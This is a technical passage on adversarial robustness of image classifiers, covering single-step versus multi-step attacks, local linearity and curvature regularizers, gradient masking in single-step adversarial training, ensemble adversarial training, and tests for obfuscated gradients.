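Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure this departure by its largest value in the box. Write $L(x)$ for the loss on the image $x$, with the weights and label fixed, and $g$ for the input gradient at $x$. The local linearity error is

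$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g^\top\delta \right| .$$

If $\gamma$ is small, FGSM does almost as well as any attack could. Let $\delta_F = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ be the FGSM perturbation and $\delta_{\max}$ the perturbation that truly maximizes the loss. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
L(x+\delta_{\max}) &\le L(x) + g^\top\delta_{\max} + \gamma \\
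&\le L(x) + g^\top\delta_F + \gamma \\
&\le L(x+\delta_F) + 2\gamma .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from the definition of $\gamma$. The second holds because $\delta_F$ maximizes $g^\top\delta$ over the box, and the third follows from the definition of $\gamma$ again, applied at the FGSM image. FGSM's loss is therefore at most $2\gamma$ below the true maximum.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose an image has one input value, the budget is 1, and moving the value by $t$ changes the loss by $0.01t - t^3$. The slope at the start is 0.01, so FGSM moves to $t = 1$, which lowers the loss by 0.99, while moving to $t = -1$ would have raised it by 0.99. The linearity error $\gamma$ is 1, and FGSM falls 1.98 short of the maximum. If the loss is convex in the input, it never lies below its linear approximation, and the shortfall is at most $\gamma$.

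Because cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of a probability, a difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the worst perturbation leaves the true class with at least $e^{-0.2} \approx 82\%$ of the probability it has under FGSM. With $\gamma = 10$, the bound is too loose to be useful.

Qin and colleagues measured the error $\gamma$ on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. It was around 0.1 for networks trained against attacks with four or more steps, but around 10 for networks trained against one or two steps, because training had made their gradients useless. They searched for the maximum with 50 steps of PGD, so the true values of $\gamma$ could be higher. A small measured value is therefore evidence that FGSM does well, but doesn't guarantee it.

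A large $\gamma$ doesn't prove that FGSM does badly, either. In the logistic regression example with a margin of 2, FGSM found the exact maximum even though $\gamma$ was at least 0.83. The loss rose to 1.31, while the linear approximation predicted 0.48.

### Curvature, budget and dimension

The next term of the Taylor expansion describes how the slope changes:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta .$$

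Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of input values. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the loss curves in different directions. If none of them exceeds $\nu$ in absolute size, and if the quadratic approximation holds, then

$$\gamma \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu\,\|\delta\|_2^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu\, n\, \epsilon^2 ,$$

since a perturbation of $n$ values by at most $\epsilon$ each has a squared length of at most $n\epsilon^2$.

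Halving the budget divides this limit by four but only halves the first-order gain $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, so a single step works relatively better at small budgets. The limit is also proportional to the number of input values $n$. At a budget of 8/255, it is about $1.5\nu$ for a CIFAR-10 image and $74\nu$ for a 224 by 224 colour image. The first-order gain grows with $n$ too. If all gradient entries have the same size, the limit divided by the gain is $\nu\epsilon\sqrt{n} / (2\|g\|_2)$, which grows only with the square root of $n$.

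If an attack splits the budget into $K$ equal steps, the same formula bounds the approximation error of each step by $\frac{1}{2}\nu n(\epsilon/K)^2$. Over all $K$ steps the errors add up to at most $\frac{1}{2}\nu n\epsilon^2/K$, so the worst-case error for ten steps is a tenth of that for one. The attack may still miss the highest loss in the box, because it chooses each step using only local information.

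In practice, only a few eigenvalues are large, so a random perturbation would mostly avoid the strongly curved directions. FGSM instead uses the input gradient, which tends to align with those directions, making the linear approximation relatively poor. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, 2018) compared the input gradient with the direction of greatest curvature at 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average cosine between them was 0.43 for an ordinary network, whereas two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

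Error in the linear approximation does not always hurt the attack. If the loss curves upwards along the step, FGSM increases it by more than the approximation predicts. The attack is weaker when the loss curves downwards, or when curvature changes the signs of the gradient along the step.

### Overshooting and turning

Suppose moving a distance $t$ along the attack direction changes the loss by $t - t^2$, and the budget is 1. The slope is $1 - 2t$, which equals 1 at the start, so the linear approximation predicts a gain of 1 for the full step, but the actual gain is 0. An attack with steps of 0.1 reaches $t = 0.5$ after five steps and stops there, because the slope is zero, with a gain of 0.25. With steps of 0.2, it ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, where the gain is 0.24.

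In that example the direction was right and the step was too long. With two or more input values, the direction itself can become wrong. Suppose changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to two values alter the loss by

$$\delta_1 + 0.1\,\delta_2 - \delta_1\delta_2 ,$$

again with a budget of 1. The gradient at the start is (1, 0.1), so FGSM raises both values by 1 and gains 0.1. Stopping partway along the same line, at 0.55, would gain 0.30. But once $\delta_1$ exceeds 0.1, the slope for the second value, $0.1 - \delta_1$, becomes negative. An attack with small steps then turns round and lowers the second value, ending at (1, −1) with a gain of 1.9. Here a shorter step recovers little of what FGSM misses, and recomputing the gradient recovers all of it.

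If an attack does worse with a larger budget, that is a sign of overshooting. A perfect attacker never does worse, because a larger box contains every perturbation that a smaller one does, but an attacker who always takes the full step can. In the $t - t^2$ example, FGSM gains 0.25 with a budget of 0.5 and nothing with a budget of 1.

Kurakin and colleagues recorded this pattern on ImageNet with an undefended Inception v3. The table gives its accuracy on attacked images.

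| Budget (pixel units) | Iterative steps | Single least-likely-class step | Iterative least-likely-class | Basic iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2–3 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 28.1% |
| 8 | 10 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 26.4% |
| 16 | 20 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 25.9% |

With the single-step attack, the network's accuracy rose from 27.2% at a budget of 8 to 29.5% at 16. The test used 50,000 images, so the rise is too large to be sampling error, and a deeper version of the network gave a similar result (30.0% and 31.6%). An attacker with a budget of 16 would have done better to use only 8. The step is designed to raise the probability of one unlikely class rather than to lower accuracy directly, so the result is only indirect evidence that it overshot its objective.

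The iterative version of the same attack kept improving as the budget grew. Its advantage over the single step rose from 7.5 percentage points at a budget of 2 to 28.8 at a budget of 16, as one would expect if the linear approximation gets worse with distance.

### How much more steps achieve on undefended networks

In their transfer tests at a budget of 16, Kurakin and colleagues measured how often each attack fooled the network used to create it. They used four undefended networks, one with ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The first figure in each cell is the ordinary error rate, and the second is the rate at which the true class is missing from the network's top five.

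| Network | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, first copy | 65% / 46% | 78% / 76% | 100% / 94% |
| Inception v3, second copy | 66% / 46% | 79% / 76% | 99% / 96% |
| Inception v3 with ELU | 70% / 55% | 74% / 74% | 100% / 96% |
| Inception v4 | 62% / 40% | 73% / 70% | 99% / 97% |

Switching from FGSM to the basic iterative method adds 4 to 13 percentage points to the top-one error rate but 19 to 30 to the top-five error rate. FGSM often pushes an image just across the nearest boundary, and the extra steps push it much further.

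The number of steps doesn't explain the difference between the two iterative attacks, because each took 20 steps under the same limit on how much each pixel could change. Nearly all the images that the basic method failed on had adversarial versions within that limit, since the other attack found them. One possible reason the basic method missed them is that the gradient of the true-class loss almost vanishes when a network is very confident, while the gradient towards an unlikely class does not.

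The difference between one step and several is larger on CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 with a budget of 4 pixel units. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM, 0.5% under seven-step PGD and 0.2% under twenty-step PGD.

Extra steps help only if together they can move the input far enough. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests classifiers for cybersecurity data, reports that PGD was weaker than FGSM at a step size of 0.01 and overtook it only at step sizes of 0.05 or more. Ten steps of 0.01 can change an input value by at most 0.10, which is one-third of a budget of 0.3.

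### Measuring and penalizing curvature

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so its Hessian has more than nine million entries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided computing them all by using the change in the gradient over a short distance $h$ in a direction $z$:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x)}{h} .$$

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its logits are zero at almost every point, even if the logits' gradients change sharply a short distance away. Besides being fast, the approximation uses a finite $h$, so it detects the gradient changes that an attack would encounter.

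They used this method to estimate the eigenvalues at 100 test images before and after adversarial fine-tuning, which trains an ordinary network for a few more epochs on attacked images. The fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature. That alone doesn't establish that lower curvature makes a network robust, because something else could cause both.

They give a theoretical reason to expect a causal link. Suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the prediction changes, and the loss is exactly quadratic near the image. Let $\nu$ now be the largest eigenvalue, assumed positive, and $u$ the direction it belongs to. The L2 length $r$ of the smallest perturbation that changes a two-class prediction then satisfies

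$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right) \le r \le \frac{|g^\top u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{(g^\top u)^2}} - 1\right).$$

For a gradient of length 1, with $c = 1$ and $g^\top u = 0.5$, the smallest perturbation would have length 1 if the loss were linear. Its length is between 0.73 and 1.00 when $\nu = 1$, and between 0.36 and 0.40 when $\nu = 10$. So, for a given slope, curvature brings adversarial examples closer to the input, as well as making them harder for one step to find.

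To test the link, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them any attacked images. Their method, CURE (curvature regularization), adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L(x) + \beta\,\left\|\nabla L(x+hz) - \nabla L(x)\right\|_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2} .$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalizing every direction would take too much computation, so CURE uses only FGSM's direction, based on the finding that the gradient usually points in a direction of high curvature. The penalty takes two backward passes to compute, and the method needs 20 epochs starting from an ordinary trained network. Training against a strong multi-step attack usually starts from scratch and needs around ten backward passes per batch.

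This table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images, then under twenty-step PGD with a budget of 8. The adversarial training figures come from earlier work.

| Network | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.9% / 0.0% | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | 94.6% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training, which is good evidence that lower curvature is part of the cause. It still trailed adversarial training by 7.4 points on one network and 4.4 on the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that effects beyond the second order, or poorly chosen settings, may explain the gap.

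The robustness was at least partly real, not just a failure of PGD to find adversarial examples. PGD with 100 steps reduced the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients left it at 44.5%. Using a stronger attack, Qin and colleagues later measured 37.6% accuracy for a published CURE network and 44.5% for a published adversarially trained one.

### The local linearity regularizer

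Qin and colleagues penalize the linearity error $\gamma$ itself. Their local linearity regularizer, LLR, trains on

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu\,\left|g^\top \delta_{\text{LLR}}\right| ,$$

where $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is most wrong, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. For each batch, the program starts from a random point in the box and takes a few gradient steps to find $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$. It then updates the network's weights to reduce the whole expression. Like adversarial training, this requires an inner search, but the search looks for the largest approximation error instead of the largest loss.

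The last term penalizes steepness, since a loss can be perfectly linear and still rise fast enough to change the prediction. For cross-entropy, however, a low loss and a small $\gamma$ already limit the slope. Cross-entropy is never negative, including at the image one gets by reversing the FGSM step:

$$0 \le L(x - \delta_F) \le L(x) - \epsilon\|g\|_1 + \gamma .$$

The first-order gain $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ can therefore be at most $L(x) + \gamma$, and the loss can't exceed $2(L(x) + \gamma)$ anywhere in the box. For the cat picture with a loss of 0.17, a linearity error of 0.1 would keep the loss at or below 0.54, so the network would still give "cat" a probability of at least 58%.

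Qin and colleagues derive a related limit from a quadratic approximation and conclude that penalizing $\gamma$ alone should be enough. Their experiments mostly support this. Leaving out the steepness term lowered accuracy under attack from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10, though the drop on ImageNet was larger, from 47.0% to 41.3%.

"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" compared LLR with reimplementations of three other methods, all using a smooth replacement for ReLU. One was TRADES, which penalizes differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. The two attacks in the table ran for 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points. The untargeted attack raises the score of whichever wrong class is currently strongest, while the multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class in turn.

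| Training (CIFAR-10, budget 8/255) | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

Changing the attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 5.2 points and the LLR network's by only 1.9. Qin and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the LLR network's more linear loss, which even a weak attack can nearly maximize. The TRADES network's accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, although TRADES doesn't penalize nonlinearity directly.

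LLR saved the most computation on ImageNet. With perturbations of up to 4/255, it needed two search steps per batch, compared with 30 for adversarial training. LLR trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 TPU cores (Google's processors for machine learning), and its accuracy under attack was 47.0% instead of 39.7%, measured on 1,000 images. The advantage disappeared at 16/255, where LLR took ten steps and reached 6.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 6.3% for a published adversarially trained network. LLR's accuracy on clean images was also 13 points lower.

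This search appears to need at least two steps. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with only the $\gamma$ penalty reached 44.5% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack with two search steps, but 1.6% with one. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) drops the search and measures the approximation error at the FGSM image. GradAlign and ELLE, two other methods for single-step training, also penalize departures from linearity.

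### When one step is nearly enough

For a two-class linear model, extra steps should not make an attack stronger. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) found this in practice when it attacked logistic regression with FGSM and PGD at three budgets. It measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The two attacks gave the same AUC to four decimal places at every budget. AUC fell from 0.9040 without an attack to 0.7580 at the largest budget.

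Adversarial training narrows the gap between single-step and multi-step attacks on deep networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared FGSM with twenty-step PGD at a perturbation budget of 4. The ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy differed by 37.8 points between the two attacks. After adversarial fine-tuning, the difference was 4.1 points, with 61.0% accuracy under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. They call this somewhat paradoxical, because the robust network is harder to fool, yet a simple attack works on it nearly as well as a complex one. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a larger gap, 10.3 points, at a budget of 8. The two networks differ in other ways, but the second-order term in the loss would lead one to expect a wider gap at a larger budget.

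Measurements on ImageNet also show that robust networks are more linear. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) takes random points near an image and compares the loss at a weighted average of two points with the same weighted average of their losses. The mean squared difference over 10,000 images was roughly 100 times smaller for robust networks than for an ordinary one. Because this measure samples points at random, it could miss a narrow region where the loss bends sharply.

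Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, compared FGSM and PGD-7 on a robust Swin transformer, a newer kind of image classifier. They retrained only its final layer on a new set of photographs, separately for each perturbation budget. The two attacks produced very similar perturbations at budgets of 4 and 8 pixel units. As the budget increased, the perturbations became less alike and FGSM grew weaker relative to PGD. Some of this change could be due to the separate training at each budget.

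Robustness doesn't guarantee that the gradient keeps its direction. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of clothing, against PGD with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, then attacked both with a budget of 0.1 and measured the cosine between successive gradients. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second, although the second was more robust, especially at a budget of 0.2 (68.2% against 8.4%). The experiment covers only one small architecture on an easy dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that a single gradient suffices just because a network is robust.

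A small gap between FGSM and PGD can also mean that both attacks miss the same perturbations. The adversarially trained network that Qin and colleagues compared with LLR was 56.8% accurate under a standard 20-step sign attack. Running an untargeted attack for 200 steps with 20 restarts lowered this by only 2.8 points, but targeting each wrong class in turn lowered it by another 5.2 points.

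## Gradient masking in networks trained on single-step attacks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network that almost completely withstood a single-step attack but failed when the same attack took several steps. The table gives the accuracy, at a budget of 8 pixel units, of an Inception v3 network with ordinary training and another trained on examples made with single least-likely-class steps.

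| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Single least-likely-class step | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Basic iterative | 26.4% | 23.5% |

Training on single-step adversarial examples raised accuracy against the single-step attack by 47 percentage points, but raised accuracy against the iterative version of that attack by about one point. Against the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network.

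### The training recipe

Each of 50 machines processed batches of 32 images. For every batch, the training program did the following:

1. It attacked 16 of the images with a least-likely-class step on the current network and put the results in place of the originals.
2. It drew a separate budget for each attacked image, between 0 and 16 pixel units, with small budgets more likely than large ones.
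3. It updated the weights on all 32 images together, giving each attacked image a weight of $\lambda = 0.3$.

With $m$ images in the batch, $k$ of them attacked, the loss was

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{attacked}} L(\theta, x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i)\right).$$

With $m = 32$ and $k = 16$, the attacked half of the batch accounted for 23% of the total weight. Attacking all 32 images instead raised accuracy at a perturbation budget of 16 by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

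Mixing clean and attacked images in each batch mattered because the network used batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. Separate clean and attacked batches would have different statistics, but at test time the network uses one set of averages for every image.

Randomizing $\epsilon$ during training also mattered. When Kurakin and colleagues kept $\epsilon$ fixed, the network became robust only to that value. This should have been a warning that the robustness was not real, because a network that is robust to all perturbations up to a large $\epsilon$ is also robust to smaller ones.

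They also tried training on iterative attacks, without success, and suspected that robustness to such attacks would need much larger networks. They still expected some protection against attackers who lack the network's weights, because iterative attacks transferred poorly between networks and their network seemed to resist the single-step attacks that transferred well.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

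Tramèr and colleagues showed that this protection was weaker than it looked, and explained why. Single-step adversarial training replaces the worst loss in the box with the loss at the attacked image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta_\theta, y)\right], \qquad \delta_\theta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

The weights $\theta$ affect both the loss and the perturbation. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore reach a low value in two ways. It can have a low loss throughout the box, which makes it robust:

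$$L(\theta, x+\delta_\theta, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0 .$$

Or its gradient can lead the attack to a harmless point while the loss elsewhere in the box stays high:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_\theta, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) .$$

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate global minimum. It is a case of gradient masking, and a low training loss can result from either this masking or real robustness.

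The argument proves only that such solutions exist, so the researchers tested whether training had found one. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after a least-likely-class step with the loss after an iterative attack, which approximates the unknown maximum. They also measured the cosine between the two perturbations and the size of the input gradient.

| Measurement | Ordinary Inception v3 | The 2016 network |
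|---|---|---|
| Single-step loss as a share of iterative loss | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between the two perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The attack on the 2016 network failed because the gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction. The loss was not flat, since the gradient was larger than the ordinary network's. Inception-ResNet v2, a second ImageNet classifier trained with the same recipe, gave a similar result, as the share fell from 17% to 8%. On MNIST the share fell for every architecture tested, in two cases to 0%. It stayed highest, at 16%, for a fully connected network whose loss was close to linear, which leaves less room for a misleading gradient.

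They also plotted the loss of the 2016 network on a plane around individual images. One axis was the sign of the network's own gradient, and the other was a perpendicular direction taken from the gradient of another Inception network, whose attacks transferred to this one. The loss curved sharply very close to the image, and the slope there poorly predicted the loss elsewhere on the plane. The plots cover only a few images, so the averages in the table are stronger evidence.

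### A cubic example

Suppose an image has one input value, the budget is 1, and changing the value by $t$ changes the loss by

$$t^3 - 0.2\,t .$$

The slope of the loss is $3t^2 - 0.2$, which is −0.2 at the clean image, $t = 0$. FGSM therefore moves to $t = -1$, which lowers the loss by 0.8, whereas moving to $t = 1$ would have raised it by 0.8. If the loss on the clean image is 1, the network gives the true class a probability of 37% on the clean image, 82% on the FGSM image and 17% on the worst image in the box. Training on the FGSM image would give a low loss and leave the loss on the worst image unchanged.

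Smaller steps from the same starting point also move in the negative direction, and they stall at $t \approx -0.26$, where the slope reaches zero and the loss has risen by only 0.03. An attack that follows the slope must start beyond $t = 0.26$ to reach $t = 1$ and the full gain of 0.8. A start drawn uniformly from the box lies beyond that point 37% of the time, and at least one of ten random starts does 99% of the time.

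An iterative attack has many more ways out of such a dip when the input has thousands of values. The 2016 network's accuracy fell to 3.0% under an iterative attack that started from the clean image, so following its gradients worked far better in a series of small steps than in a single step.

### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM does this with a random step of size $\alpha < \epsilon$:

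$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\right).$$

Each value moves by $\alpha$ and then by $\epsilon - \alpha$, so the total change stays within the budget. The attack still needs only one gradient. In the cubic example with $\alpha = 0.5$, the random step leads to $-0.5$ or $0.5$. The slope is positive at both points, so the attack ends at 0 or 1, and its average gain is 0.4. A two-step iterative attack with steps of 0.5 goes to $-0.5$ and back to 0, so it gains nothing.

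Tramèr and colleagues compared the least-likely-class versions of these attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16/256 and $\alpha$ set to half the budget. The table gives the error rates.

| Network | Single step | Random step, then single step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on single steps | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
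| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained on single steps | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the 2016 network, the random step more than doubled the error rate. The last two attacks differ only in their first half-step, which is random in one and follows the gradient in the other. Since the random one worked better, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the gradients at the image were worse than random directions. That holds for Inception v3 but not for Inception-ResNet v2, where two gradient steps caused more errors.

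The random step also strengthened the attack on the ordinary networks. If their loss were linear, the random step would have roughly halved the attack's gain, because random changes mostly cancel out. Part of the improvement may come from the shorter gradient step, since a single least-likely-class step of size 16 was already slightly too long on an ordinary Inception v3.

Training on the stronger attack, R+FGSM, was not enough to make a network robust. On MNIST, a network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on R+FGSM images correctly classified more than 90% of such images, but only 18.0% of images made with twenty-step PGD.

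### Transferred attacks that beat white-box ones

Gradient masking does not protect a network against perturbations computed on another network. The next table gives error rates under a least-likely-class step with the same budget of 16/256, grouped by the network used to compute the gradient.

| Network under attack | Clean | Its own gradient | Gradient from Inception v4 | Gradient from ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 |
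|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 42.1% |
| Inception v3, trained on single steps | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained on single steps | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 30.6% |

The ordinary network was by far the most vulnerable to attacks using its own gradient, but the two networks trained on single-step attacks were more vulnerable to attacks using another network's gradient. An attacker with access to a network's weights should do at least as well as one without it, because both can use another network's gradient. The error rates of 26.6% and 21.4% therefore reflect a failure of the attack.

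Steps computed on the 2016 network were also weak against other networks. They produced an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for steps computed on an ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore made the network's perturbations less damaging in general, as well as teaching it to resist them.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was to take most of the attacks from networks that training could not change. Ensemble adversarial training works as follows:

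1. Train a few ordinary networks and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch, choose one source network, either a frozen one or the network in training.
3. Compute least-likely-class steps on the source for half the images in the batch, and substitute them for the originals.
4. Update the weights of the network in training, and go on to the next batch.

If a perturbation comes from a frozen network's gradient, the network being trained cannot weaken it by changing its own gradient. These attacks also require less computation per batch, because the frozen networks' gradients can be computed in advance. However, Inception v3 took 280 epochs to converge, compared with 187 for the 2016 recipe.

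Tramèr and colleagues tested the method by transferring 20 attacks from three networks not used in training. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of these attacks.

| Network | Clean | Own single step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Trained on its own steps | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble training, two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
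| Ensemble training, three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Trained on its own steps | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble training, two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training lowered the worst error by about seven points in each family, though clean accuracy fell slightly. It also reduced masking. For Inception v3, the single-step attack's loss as a share of the iterative attack's loss rose from 7% to 13% with two frozen networks and 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%.

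Although their gradients were more informative, the networks remained vulnerable to white-box attackers. Iterative attacks and random-start steps on the networks' own gradients still caused about as many errors as on the 2016 network. On MNIST, the benefit against transferred attacks varied. For the nearly linear architecture, adding one frozen network raised the worst error from 32.5% to 38.6%, while adding three lowered it to 29.8%.

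The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition for defences, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of images. After Tramèr and colleagues released its weights, most of the leading final entries built on it. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks.

### How it fared under later attacks

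Tramèr and colleagues gave a theoretical bound on the error under future transferred attacks, provided these were not much stronger on average than the ones in training. Within a year, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) produced stronger ones in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* by computing iterative attacks on a network they had trained against multi-step attacks. These images lowered the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 to 47.1%, from a previous worst case of 66.6%. Kannan and colleagues suggested that earlier tests had missed this weakness because every source network had been trained on at most two attack steps. They reported accuracy under white-box attacks of 1.3% for ensemble training, 1.5% for the 2016 recipe and 0.7% for ordinary training.

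Kannan and colleagues' own defence, which penalizes differences between the logits for a clean image and its attacked version, reached 27.9% accuracy in the same white-box test, with attacks of up to ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran up to 1,000 steps on the released network and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figure came from different, unreleased networks. On the released one, the loss was sometimes bumpier near the images than an ordinary network's, so attacks needed more steps but still succeeded. Multi-step training can therefore produce misleading gradients too, at least with this penalty.

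Attackers also learned to transfer images from ordinary networks more effectively. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) suggests that defended networks resist these images largely because they rely on different regions of an image than ordinary networks do, and introduces an attack that depends less on those regions. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), attacks computed on two ordinary Inception networks together succeeded on 89.5%, 90.0% and 82.5% of images against the three ensemble-trained networks, so little remains of the protection that ensemble training offered in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues had gained nothing from attacking several networks at once, but Wang and colleagues find that such attacks consistently do better on convolutional networks.

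### Tests for masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists five signs that a defence is masking its gradients. The paper distinguishes masking that a network learns, as in single-step training, from "obfuscated gradients", which result from the defence's design, such as the use of an operation with no derivative. The table applies these five signs as tests to the 2016 ImageNet network.

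| Sign of masking | The 2016 network |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than iterative ones | Present in one comparison: a random-start step caused 64.8% errors and two gradient steps 58.3%. Absent with more steps. |
| Attacks made without the network's weights do better than white-box ones | Present for single steps: 36.3% errors against 26.6%. Absent for iterative attacks, which caused 98.5%. |
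| An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images | Neither group reports this test, but the iterative attack already caused 98.5% errors at a budget of 16. |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Neither group reports this test, which takes 100,000 or more random points per image. |
| A larger budget does not make the attack more successful | Present for the single step: accuracy was 73.5%, 74.0%, 74.5% and 73.9% at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Absent for the iterative attack, under which accuracy fell from 29.1% to 1.5%. |

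The signs appear when the attacker takes only one or two steps and disappear under a longer attack. A tester who tried only single-step attacks would have had two warnings, the transferred attacks and the flat accuracy. But flat accuracy alone is weak evidence, because the ordinary network's accuracy under the single-step attack also hardly changed with the budget. Athalye and colleagues also caution that the five signs may not cover every case.

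Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, was designed to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. Transferred attacks reduced this to 67%, which is the second sign in the table. Athalye and colleagues then kept the encoding in the forward pass but used a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without the encoding.

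Testers still use these signs. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran 400 steps of PGD with a large budget on defences that compress images. One defence survived, and the paper attributed its apparent robustness to masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that a larger budget did not reliably help the attack on one classifier for voting data, and traced the masking in its networks to limited numerical precision. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, found that no single procedure yet covers every kind of system.

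### Masking without label leaking

Gradient masking and label leaking can both make a single-step test overstate a network's robustness, and a network can have both. Attacking with the predicted class instead of the true label guards against leaking but not against masking. Exposing masking takes a better search for adversarial examples, using more steps, random starts or gradients from another network.

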